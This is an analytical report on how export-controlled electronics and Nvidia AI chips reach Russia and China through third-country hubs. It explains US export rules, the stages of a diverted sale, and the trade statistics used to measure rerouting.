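# Transshipment Hubs in Sanctions Evasion and AI Chip Smuggling

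## How goods under export control pass through third countries

When governments restrict exports of certain goods to Russia, Iran or China, some of those goods still arrive through countries that did not adopt the restrictions or do little to enforce them. Officials call these countries transshipment hubs. Controlled goods pass through a hub, or someone buys them there, before they reach a buyer who cannot get them directly. The most frequently cited hubs are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Hong Kong, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and, for AI hardware, Malaysia and Singapore.

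Two different trades use these routes. Russia and Iran want electronics for missiles and drones, much of it cheap and ordinary, such as memory chips, capacitors and radio modules. Chinese firms want the processors that train and run large AI models, especially those from the US company Nvidia, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

### Export controls, sanctions and diversion

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain places, users or uses. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named persons, companies, sectors or countries. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send that company goods covered by US export rules. The Treasury can put the same company on its sanctions list, which freezes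 the company's US assets and bars Americans from doing business with it.

Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, is usually lawful, and some economies depend on it. Singapore's trade is worth three times its GDP, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025). The minister was answering a question about Nvidia, which had booked 22% of its sales to customers with operations in Singapore, although only about 1% of the chips physically came to the island. Regional head offices paid for the rest in Singapore and took delivery elsewhere. This is normal for multinationals, and it means that invoices are a poor guide to where hardware is located.

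Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or licensed. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US export regulations, treats an export that will pass through other countries as an export to the final country. An exporter who knows that a crate for Dubai will go on to Moscow therefore needs whatever licence an export to Moscow requires. Diversion thus requires someone to lie to the exporter, or the exporter to lie to the government.

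### How US rules apply to goods abroad

Unlike most countries' export controls, which matter little once goods have left, US controls cover every item of US origin wherever it is and apply again at each later step. BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines a re-export as a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. US rules also cover a change of user or use within a single foreign country, called an in-country transfer. For example, they regulate a Malaysian company's resale of servers to another Malaysian company.

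Foreign-made goods come under US export rules in two ways. The first is by content. A product is covered if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran. If a radio made in Turkey sells for $10,000 and contains $2,000 of controlled US chips, then on this test alone US rules cover its sale to Iran but not to Russia.

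The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which matters far more for chips. Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, and a finished one may contain nothing shipped from the United States. The rule still covers it if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory uses US machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. BIS has written separate versions for different targets. The version for Russia applies when there is "knowledge" that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, and the version for Iran is similar. The version for AI chips applies to every destination.

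Under these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape liability simply by ignoring warning signs. Liability still depends largely on what the seller can plausibly claim it believed.

BIS points out that an item can be covered by US export controls without needing a licence. An ordinary memory chip can usually go from Texas to Istanbul without a licence, but the same chip needs one to go from Istanbul to Moscow. The violation therefore tends to happen where no US customs officer is present.

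### Why the hub has no duty to enforce another state's rules

Officers at a transshipment hub work for the hub's government, and its law may not ban the shipments that US or EU export controls prohibit. *State Responsibility for “Targeted Sanctions”* (Tzanakopoulos, 2019) explains why. When the UN Security Council adopts economic measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Article 25 makes them binding on every member state. Measures that the US or the EU adopts alone do not bind other states in this way. Russia and China can each veto Council measures, so no UN measures support the controls on either country. Iran is a partial exception because UN measures against it were reinstated in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute that they are in force.

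Singaporean minister Balakrishnan told parliament that two hundred countries could each issue unilateral export measures, and that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them. Singapore does enforce, through its own statute, the export control lists that groups of states agree on. Its Ministry of Trade and Industry explains in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that a state may legislate about conduct abroad but cannot enforce that law on another state's territory without consent. After a March 2026 US indictment over AI technology diverted to China, Singapore's home affairs minister replied in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws. Hong Kong's government takes the same position.

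Hubs still have room to cooperate. A false customs declaration is an offence in most hubs whatever the goods, and Singapore says it will act on such deception. A hub can also write a foreign control into its own law. Malaysia did so on 14 July 2025, when it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), its trade ministry told companies to respect the relevant international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions.

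Secondary sanctions penalize, or threaten to penalize, foreign firms and banks that deal with a sanctioned party. Tzanakopoulos considers their legality "highly questionable", and many governments reject them outright. A bank in Dubai or Almaty that needs access to dollars may still comply with them.

### The stages of a diverted sale

The UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion* (2025), a guide for exporters, describes a chain that runs from supplier to intermediary to front company to the true end user, and notes that not every purchase uses every link. For example, a Russian drone factory that needs several thousand navigation chips might get them through an intermediary and a front company.

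A sanctioned factory does not order from the manufacturer directly, because sellers first check a customer's name against sanctions lists. It uses a front company, which buys the goods in its own name to hide the real buyer. The front may be a registered business or only a name on paper. It is not yet on any sanctions list, so screening does not flag it, and the seller has to judge whether the customer is suspicious. Warning signs include a founding date after 24 February 2022, when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and an address shared with a dozen similar firms. Another is an order that does not fit the customer's business, such as the UK guide's example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

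The next party is a distributor or trading company, often in the hub, that probably also does honest business. It may name the front as the end user, or claim to be the end user itself. The manufacturer can ask for a signed end-user certificate and compare the order with what the distributor normally buys. If a customer turns down installation and training that would normally come with the product, that is a reason to look more closely. If the goods and the declared destination require a licence, a government official examines the deal at this point. Most ordinary electronics going to Turkey or the UAE don't need a licence, so no official examines the deal in advance.

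A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, then moves the goods. Customs at the port of origin can check the declared code, value and recipient. People who want to avoid attention enter a code for uncontrolled goods, split the invoice to stay below a value limit, or list the forwarder as the final destination. The New Zealand Sanctions Unit's *Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that forwarders in transit hubs redirect goods to sanctioned countries with or without the original exporter's knowledge.

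In the hub, the chips may clear customs, sit in a warehouse or change hands several times. BIS can ask to see them, which it calls a post-shipment verification, but its officers abroad must work within the host country's law. The onward shipment travels under a new invoice from a new seller. Only the hub's own export controls can stop it there, if the hub has any that cover these goods, and Russian customs has no reason to object when it arrives.

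Payment often takes a different route from the goods. Banks check these payments for warning signs such as a payer in a country with no other part in the deal, requests to use small foreign banks or cryptocurrency, and prices well above the market rate. A bank usually has more to lose from US penalties than a newly formed trading company, so it may refuse a transaction that everyone else in the chain let through.

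All of these checks rely largely on documents from people who may be lying, and each firm or official sees only one leg of the journey. The UK guide says that no single warning sign is conclusive. For example, a new company with a sparse website and a large order for circuits could be either a front or a start-up.

### What the hubs offer

The UAE has dozens of free zones, where foreigners can own companies outright and import goods duty-free for re-export. It also publishes no product-level trade figures through the UN's trade database, as Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, point out for the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv.

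Hong Kong is a free port where registering a company is quick and cheap. It is among the world's largest exporters of integrated circuits, most of which are made elsewhere. US export rules treat it as part of China, so sending an AI chip to Hong Kong requires the same licence as sending it to Shanghai.

Turkey has a customs union with the EU for industrial goods, short routes to Russia, and a large manufacturing sector with good reason to import components.

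Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union, the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), with Russia, Belarus and Armenia. Goods that have cleared customs in one member can generally move to another without a customs declaration, a rule that BRACE Law Firm's *Contracts Between Russian and Kyrgyz Companies* traces to Article 25 of the union's treaty. The think tank FDD (2026) says the open borders and light inspections create an opening for sanctioned goods. But Kazakhstan has banned the export of 106 categories of goods to Russia, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*. Russia also plans tighter checks on goods from its EAEU partners because cheap imports undercut Russian producers, according to Fergana News's *Russia to Tighten Customs Control on Border with Kazakhstan*.

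Malaysia and Singapore have large electronics industries, busy ports and a fast-growing number of data centres, so a buyer there has an ordinary reason to order thousands of AI servers.

Most of these places have enough lawful trade to hide diverted goods. Western exports of sensitive electronics to Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey are so large that Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate the lawful trade from what goes on to Russia. Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, needs few of these goods itself, so a surge in imports stands out, but the open border makes it easy to move goods on to Russia.

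### The common high priority list

BIS worked with the EU, Japan and the UK on a list to show companies which goods to worry about. It covers 50 types of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes, called common high priority (CHP) items. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies each by its six-digit customs code and sorts them as follows.

| Tier | Codes | Contents | Why it matters |
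| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits: processors, memories, amplifiers, others | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia makes few, and few firms worldwide make them |
| 2 | 5 | Radio and navigation equipment, capacitors, other electrical parts | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, antennas, cameras | Found in Russian weapons; more suppliers exist |
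| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical sights, navigation instruments, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other weapon components |
| 4.A | 11 | Machines for making chips, printed circuits, test equipment | Needed to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | Needed to cut and shape metal parts |

The list made it possible to follow the trade because customs services everywhere record these codes. But the codes are broad: a single one covers every kind of processor, from washing-machine controllers to parts that need a licence almost anywhere. The 50 codes also cover the export-control class that includes Nvidia's AI processors. The value of trade under a Tier 1 code therefore does not show whether the goods include many missile parts or none.

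### Controls on AI chips since 2022

BIS has repeatedly rewritten its AI chip rules. In October 2022 it began to require licences to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. That stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them under the limit.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. The same rules extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries, including the UAE, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, but not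 to Malaysia or Singapore.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) recounts. Nvidia had designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, for China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which halted sales, but in July it agreed to grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, with a 25% cut for the US government. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended licensing to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and to data centres that rent large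 amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

For most of this period, a US supplier did not need a licence to ship an H100 server to Kuala Lumpur. But it was illegal to send the server on to China, or to sell it knowing that someone would.

### Three kinds of buyer

How well a hub works depends on who is buying. Procurement networks for sanctioned states, such as those that supply Russian and Iranian weapons factories, have to hide the real user from start to finish. They mostly need cheap parts small enough to fit in a suitcase, and they can pay several times the normal price because a chip is a small part of a missile's cost.

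US rules bind the people who sell and ship AI servers, but they are not Chinese law, so a Chinese firm can generally own and run the servers in China. This makes concealment much less important once the servers have crossed the Chinese border. However, a server is heavy, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and is of limited use alone. A firm that trains large models needs thousands of processors of the same type, with spare parts and someone to repair them.

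An unlisted buyer in the hub is on no sanctions or export-control list and intends to use the goods there, whatever the purpose. This buyer needs no onward shipment and often no false papers, and the whole purchase may be lawful. A front company looks the same to a supplier, so both face the same checks. But evidence about seized shipments or smugglers' prices is a poor guide to what an unlisted buyer faces, because most of the risks and costs it reflects come from shipping goods onward, which this buyer does not do.

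### Four measures of reliability

Whether a hub is a reliable source for any of these buyers depends on four measures. The first two are availability, which is whether the buyer can get a particular item within a useful time, and quantity, which is how many the buyer can get per order and per year. A market where anyone can find eight processors may still be unable to supply eight thousand.

The price premium is the percentage by which the buyer's price exceeds what an authorised customer pays for the same item. Risk of interruption is the chance that the goods never arrive. In one of its two forms, a shipment fails because of seizure, fraud or a bank refusing the payment. Buyers can plan for that by ordering extra. If the premium is *m* and a share *p* of shipments is lost at the buyer's expense, each item that arrives costs (1 + *m*) / (1 − *p*) times the normal price. With a premium of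 40% and one shipment in ten lost, that is about 1.56 times the normal price. If the seller bears the loss, the premium already includes it.

A whole route can also close because the hub changes its law or its banks become afraid to handle the trade. Every order on that route then fails at once, so ordering extra does not help. The buyer needs a second route, or enough stock to last until another opens.

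## What trade statistics show about Russia's suppliers

Trade statistics are the main evidence on quantity, but Russia stopped publishing its imports by product in 2022. It still publishes total imports, which were $279.0 billion in 2025, 1.4% less than in 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia's trade balance surplus decreases 8.2% in 2025 to $139.3 bln* (2026). Researchers have to use other countries' records to find out how much of that was spent on chips or machine tools.

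### Reconstructing imports from partners' figures

Two countries record most cross-border sales, one as an export and the other as an import. If Russia withholds its figures, researchers can add up what its partners report selling to it. Economists call the results mirror statistics. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), for example, combines the reports of 38 countries, which accounted for 80% of Russia's trade in 2019.

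The same method can detect rerouting. In an invented example, the EU sells $100 million of routers a year to Russia and $10 million to one of Russia's neighbours, which exports $1 million of routers to Russia. Then the EU bans direct sales to Russia, and they drop to zero. A year later, the neighbour's purchases from the EU have risen by $80 million to $90 million, and its reported exports to Russia have risen by $75 million to $76 million. If the neighbour doesn't make routers, most of the additional ones are most likely being resold to Russia, replacing about three quarters of the supply it lost.

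The neighbour's imports from the EU rose by 800% and its exports to Russia by 7,500%. These percentages are large because trade started from a very low level, so it is hard to judge how much Russia received without knowing the amounts. The match between the imports and exports is also circumstantial, since nobody has tracked individual routers from one border to the other. Even honestly reported figures rarely agree exactly, because exporters usually report prices without freight and importers report prices that include it.

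Researchers used to get better data from individual Russian customs declarations, which reached them through unofficial channels. A declaration can identify the producer, the seller, the place of dispatch and the Russian buyer. These records were fairly complete up to 2023 but have deteriorated since. In The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025), journalists found that about 180 categories of sanctioned goods, including integrated circuits, routers and navigation devices, had disappeared from the 2025 data. Importers that dealt only in microchips had dropped out of the customs database, although there was no sign in tax records that they had shut down or shrunk much. If these firms had relabelled their chips, their turnover would have reappeared under another code. The journalists concluded that Russian customs had stopped saving the records.

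### The KSE Institute's tracker

The KSE Institute's tracker of CHP items is the most detailed reconstruction of Russia's imports of weapon components. For the April 2026 edition, Risinger and colleagues combined the exports to Russia that each country reports to Comtrade, the UN's trade database, with monthly figures from Chinese customs for 2025. They left out November and December 2025 because the Chinese data for those months looked incomplete.

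The countries in the data supply 97–98% of Russia's imports of all goods. Coverage of CHP items is probably worse, because data are missing for several countries used for rerouting. The UAE is missing entirely. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024 and Vietnam's in December 2023. Thailand's stop in February 2025, when its CHP exports to Russia reached $32 million, the highest monthly total on record.

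Risinger and colleagues use "sanctions coalition" for the governments that imposed export controls on Russia: the EU, the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Switzerland and a few others. After the invasion, Russia's CHP imports fell to well under half of their earlier average, and their value stayed down by more than half for an extended period. Chinese sales restored some of the trade from late 2022, but the total has not returned to its pre-war level. Direct exports from the coalition have almost disappeared. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland stopped almost at once, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped only during 2023. China supplied 25–30% of Russia's CHP items before the war and now supplies about 75%.

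A country's share of Russia's imports can rise even as its sales fall. In the tracker's July 2026 edition, Risinger and colleagues give the example of parts for radar, transmission equipment and displays. China's share of Russia's imports of these parts rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025, while the value of its sales fell by more than half. Its share rose because Vietnam and the coalition had left the market. By contrast, Chinese suppliers of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, had replaced nearly all of the coalition's sales by 2023.

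Integrated circuits, which make up Tier 1 of the list, have been the hardest goods to replace. Russia used to get most of them from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. This jumped to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russian buyers were stockpiling. Hong Kong is now the largest source, but Risinger and colleagues find that its monthly sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch trade alone. Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Russia*, which republishes UN figures, allows a rough check. It lists $190.4 million of integrated circuits for 2025, or about $16 million a month, which is four fifths of the ordinary Dutch flow before allowing for any rise in prices.

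The July edition gives Hong Kong a somewhat larger role. Risinger and colleagues find that Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, took over the coalition's volumes for processors and for the catch-all code "other integrated circuits". They suspect that most of these chips are still coalition products.

Russia found new suppliers outside both the West and China for bearings, optical sights and other mechanical parts (Tier 3.B). Imports from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand grew enormously, although those from Malaysia collapsed after August 2024. Because Kazakhstan and Thailand have stopped reporting trade data, Risinger and colleagues think Russia's imports of these goods have probably declined little. Tier 4.B, which covers computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, is the only tier in which imports have grown since the controls began. Russia used to buy these goods overwhelmingly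 from coalition countries and now depends on Chinese makers.

### China as a supplier and as a relay

Export statistics put two kinds of sales to Russia under "China". Some come from suppliers, such as a Chinese factory that sells its own bearings, and closing a transshipment route does nothing to stop them. Others come from relays, such as a Shenzhen trader who buys American chips and ships them to Moscow, which is the same role a trader in Dubai or Bishkek plays.

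*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses the old customs records to classify $8.77 billion of Russian imports from January to October 2023 in four different ways. The goods were all on the CHP list, which then had 45 codes.

| Place | Producer's head office | Factory | Final seller to Russia | Place of dispatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
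| Sanctions coalition | 43.9% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Mainland China | 41.0% | 63.1% | 38.0% | 53.2% |
| Hong Kong | in "other" | in "other" | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Turkey | in "other" | in "other" | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| UAE | in "other" | in "other" | 3.3% | 5.0% |

A US company's processor might be made in Malaysia, sold by a Hong Kong firm and shipped to Russia from Shenzhen. It counts as American in the first column, as Malaysian in the second, as a Hong Kong sale in the third and as a Chinese shipment in the fourth. Export reports from Russia's trading partners come closest to the fourth column, where coalition countries have almost no share. Yet at least 43.9% of the goods were products of coalition companies, including $351 million from Intel and $269 million from Analog Devices.

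The gap between 43.9% and 4.8% has two main causes. Some goods left coalition factories and went through intermediaries. Others were made for coalition companies in factories outside the coalition, about two thirds of them (by value) in China. A US-branded router may therefore never have been in the United States, in which case US customs could not have stopped it.

*Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026), a set of slides from the KSE Institute, reports that about 67% of Russia's CHP imports now come from producers outside the coalition, up from 55% in 2023. Goods made in coalition countries and relayed through third countries account for 16%, down from 21%. Another 13% are coalition companies' goods made elsewhere, down from 18%. The 2023 figure for relayed goods agrees with the customs records, in which coalition factories made 20.9% of the total. The newer figures are less certain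 because Shkurenko does not explain how the KSE Institute arrived at them, and notes that public trade data cannot separate Chinese companies' own products from Western goods sent through China.

If the estimates are roughly right, most of Russia's supply no longer depends on transshipment in the strict sense. Transshipment hubs still matter for goods that China does not make well enough, and the trade in integrated circuits suggests that these goods include many chips.

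### Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan has the most striking percentages. When the EU restricted two kinds of exports to the country in April 2026, it based its case on the pattern in the router example. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of CHP items from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800% higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of CHP items to Russia were 1,200% higher. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, and others describe these as eight-fold and twelve-fold rises, but the percentages mean that imports were almost nine times their pre-war level and exports were thirteen times theirs.

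The regulation gives no amounts, and Kyrgyzstan bought few of these goods before the war. Its foreign ministry objected to unilateral measures against third countries and said it had supplied every document the European Commission asked for. *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (Fergana News, 2026), which reports this reply, includes no competing figures from the ministry.

One of the two restricted codes covers network equipment such as switches and routers. Risinger and colleagues find that this code accounts for almost all of the increase in the coalition's Tier 2 exports to the EAEU countries other than Russia. The growth came mainly from Sweden, the US and Latvia. The Netherlands had been Russia's main supplier of network equipment before the war, but its exports to the other EAEU countries did not show the same growth. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that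 the old supplier kept its Russian customers and rerouted its shipments through those countries.

Chips seem to pass through two hubs, Hong Kong and then Kyrgyzstan, on their way to Russia. S&P Global's *Are transshipment hubs facilitating the movement of Western-made components to Russia* (2024) found a steep rise in Kyrgyz exports of Tier 1 goods to Russia, although Kyrgyzstan did not import many of them from the US. Its main source was Hong Kong. US export statistics would record Hong Kong as the destination of a chip sent this way.

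Kyrgyzstan's trade records are poor even without sanctions evasion. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, compared official figures for 2025 and found that China recorded $27.2 billion of trade with Kyrgyzstan, while Kyrgyzstan recorded $4.97 billion. The $22 billion gap covers trade of every kind, not just goods for Russia, and much of the problem is older than the war. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reordering Central Asia* (2026) says both countries' figures are probably wrong, with the truth somewhere between them. It cites a 2022 estimate that traders had smuggled $60 billion of Chinese goods into Kyrgyzstan over twenty years, an average of $3 billion a year. The present gap is several times larger than that average, so smuggling has probably grown, but these figures don't show how much of it involves controlled goods.

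The onward leg is even harder to measure because it crosses the EAEU's open borders. GlobalSource Partners' *Kyrgyzstan has yet to convincingly rein in opaque trade flows* uses "errors and omissions" in the balance of payments as a sign of re-exports to Russia. When traders sell goods without a record, money enters the country with no recorded export to explain it, and the central bank records the difference under this item. In 2024 it equalled 17% of Kyrgyzstan's GDP, according to bne IntelliNews' *Opaque balance-of-payments flows keep sanctions risks hanging over Kyrgyzstan, GlobalSource says*. Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan has ‘found’ a further $865 million in foreign trade* (2026) describes how the statistics office corrected its figure for the country's 2025 trade upward by about $865 million in July 2026. All of the increase was trade with other EAEU members.

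### Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan

Among the EAEU countries, Kazakhstan is the most common destination for coalition goods that may be on their way to Russia. It sold Russia about $8.1 billion of goods of all kinds in 2025, calculated from total exports and Russia's share in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan’s Top 10 Export Partners Account for Nearly 80% of Trade* (2026).

Kazakhstan's exports of common high-priority (CHP) items to Russia rose by more than 400% in 2022 but have fallen sharply in the past two years, according to a Washington group's report described in Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026). The report also says that flows of some CHP items from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025. Most of the decline in Kazakhstan's exports came after February 2024. The KSE Institute has no Kazakh figures for that period,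 so its tracker cannot be used to confirm the decline.

Chip exports were small even when they were growing fastest. S&P Global puts 2023 exports of Tier 1 goods to Russia at $18.3 million from Kazakhstan and $25.5 million from Armenia, up from almost nothing in 2021. Together, these equal a little more than two months of Dutch sales at the 2021 rate. These figures support Risinger and colleagues' finding that there is little evidence of large-scale diversion of coalition exports through the EAEU. They do not rule out a flow that is small in dollars but important to a particular weapons factory.

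Kharon reports that Kazakhstan's exports to Russia have risen by only 14% while its imports from the EU have risen by nearly 70%, and that analysts see the gap as a sign of hidden onward trade. This is weaker evidence than the Kyrgyz figures, because both flows rose in the router example, while Kazakhstan's recorded exports to Russia rose only modestly. Trucks may be carrying goods across the open border unrecorded, or Kazakh firms may be buying more European goods for their own use, including goods that once came through Russian distributors.

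China's and Kazakhstan's figures for their 2025 trade also disagree, at $48.7 billion and $34.1 billion. The Caspian Post's *Trade Data Gaps Between China and Central Asian States* describes these as Chinese deliveries to Kazakhstan. They are more likely totals for two-way trade, because the article also gives $27.2 billion for Chinese deliveries to Kyrgyzstan, which is RFE/RL's figure for trade in both directions. The gap is proportionally smaller than Kyrgyzstan's, but at nearly $15 billion it is still too large for freight costs to explain.

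Uzbekistan is outside the EAEU, and the evidence that goods are transshipped through it to Russia is mostly the growth in Chinese exports to Uzbekistan. These have doubled since February 2022 and reached nearly $1.5 billion in August 2025. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks most of them are transshipped to Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Uzbekistan’s foreign trade climbs 20% to $51bn in Jan-Aug* (2025). If just over half of the August amount went on to Russia every month, the total would be about $9 billion a year. But Uzbekistan's National Statistics Committee records only $4.3 billion of exports to Russia in 2025, including Uzbekistan's own products. If Brooks is right, a very large amount of trade must be missing from Uzbek export records, which is possible if the goods only pass through in transit. But Uzbekistan's imports from all countries also grew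 by 11.8% in the first eight months of 2025, so local demand probably accounts for part of the rise in Chinese exports.

### Turkey, the UAE and Hong Kong

Turkey keeps better records than the Central Asian countries, and its trade with Russia is shrinking. Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024) reports that Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by 28.3% in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, after the US threatened sanctions on banks that handled Russian payments. Exports for all of 2024 were $8.56 billion, according to UN figures republished in Trading Economics' *Turkey Exports of vehicles other than railway, tramway to Russia*, and they fell another 21% to $6.73 billion in 2025.

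Most of that trade has nothing to do with weapon electronics. Trading Economics' *Turkey Exports to Russia* lists $823 million of fruit and nuts for 2025 and only $247 million of electrical and electronic goods. Machinery, at $1.23 billion, includes some CHP items, such as machine tools and bearings, but also a great deal of ordinary equipment. Russia's imports from Turkey of products the EU had sanctioned did rise early in the war, by 224% between 2021 and 2023, according to the French research centre CEPII (2025).

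Customs records for 2023 show that 5.0% of Russia's CHP imports, worth about $440 million over ten months, were dispatched from the UAE. Trading partners' reports can be added up to show what enters the UAE, but no published figures show how much leaves it for Russia. A fall in recorded CHP trade could therefore mean that Russia is buying less, or that more of its purchases go through Dubai.

Hong Kong does publish trade figures, but they are hard to reconcile with the Russian customs records. Those records show $2.0 billion of CHP goods leaving Hong Kong for Russia in the first ten months of 2023. For all of 2025, Hong Kong reported only $1.65 billion in total exports to Russia, including $896 million of electrical and electronic equipment.

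Some of the difference is probably a real decline. The US Commerce Department found that transshipment of CHP items through Hong Kong fell by 28% between January and May 2024, compared with 19% for mainland China, according to The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*. The rest may be due to under-reporting. Risinger and colleagues compared UN figures with Russian customs records and found that Russia's trading partners had under-reported CHP exports by more than freight costs could explain. Their preliminary analysis suggests that China and Hong Kong are two important sources of the discrepancy.

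### What trade figures miss

Some goods never enter the hub where the sale takes place. In the 2023 customs records, Hong Kong companies sold 30.9% of Russia's CHP imports, but only 22.7% left from Hong Kong. At least 8% of the total, about $700 million, was therefore sold by Hong Kong companies but shipped from elsewhere. Hong Kong's trade statistics would not have included those sales even if every officer and trader had been honest.

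Overland routes produce the opposite error. A truck from Latvia to Kazakhstan normally drives through Russia. If the driver unloads near Moscow, Latvia still records an export to Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan records nothing, and Russia does not publish its figures. Comparing Latvian exports with Kazakh imports might reveal the missing goods, if Kazakhstan publishes figures for the same product and month. The risk of such diversion is one reason the EU bans the transit of many goods through Russia.

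False declarations distort the data at every stage. A trader who declares a $100,000 shipment at $20,000 removes four fifths of its value from the statistics, and one who enters the wrong customs code removes all of it from the CHP total. The Insider mentions an extreme case in which papers for Iranian Shahed attack drones described them as motor boats.

When prices rise, trade figures measured by value overstate growth in the quantity of goods shipped. China's exports of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76% in value between 2021 and 2024 but shrank by 13% in volume, according to research described in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

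Lawful demand is the hardest of these problems to fix with better data. Even before the war, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's CHP exports, so a large hub could absorb Russia's former purchases without a visible rise in its own imports. A surge does stand out in small economies such as Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, but the amounts there are the smallest.

### Has Russia's supply fallen?

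The KSE Institute's publications seem to disagree. The 2026 tracker shows CHP imports down by more than half for an extended period. In January 2024, however, Bilousova and colleagues found that these imports had almost recovered, averaging $932 million a month in 2023, only 10% below the $1.04 billion average before the controls. For a wider set of components, they found a fall of 28.8%.

The two results come from different records. Bilousova and colleagues used Russian declarations, which include shipments from the UAE and goods that partners under-report. The tracker uses partners' reports, and its makers say it undercounts evasion. If it missed the same share of trade before and after the invasion, the percentage fall would be unaffected. But that share has probably grown, since the threat of secondary sanctions gives governments and traders a reason to hide sales to Russia, so the true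 fall in value may be smaller than the tracker suggests. The number of items may still have fallen a lot, because Russia now pays more for many of them.

The comparison with pre-war imports also depends on the baseline. Russian firms stocked up before the invasion, and CHP imports averaged $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the pre-war monthly average drops from $1.04 billion to about $890 million. Imports in 2023 were slightly above that lower average in dollar terms, compared with the published figure of 10% below the pre-war average.

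More recent figures look worse for Russia. China reported $1.9 billion of CHP exports to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*, an analysis by SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre on Eastern Europe. If that was 75–85% of Russia's CHP imports, the total was some $370–420 million a month, less than half of even the lower pre-war average. The comparison is rough because it mixes partners' reports with Russian records. But imports could have matched that average only if more than half of them went unreported.

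Russia's official figures also point to less trade through intermediaries. Russia allows "parallel imports", goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's consent. These came to $20.9 billion in January–November 2025, down 45% from $37.9 billion a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). The scheme covers iPhones and other consumer products, so the decline is better evidence about the general trade in Western brands than about the trade in missile parts. The decline could also reflect a switch to Chinese brands.

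The statistics support fairly well the claim that export controls reduced Russia's total supply, especially of integrated circuits. Those who argue that Russia still gets what it needs for its weapons rely mostly on other evidence. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government estimates that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 a month by the end of 2023. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* (2026) cites a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia's arms industry has grown under sanctions. Among the trade figures, the growth in machine tool imports fits this view best, because those machines add to the capacity of weapons factories for years.

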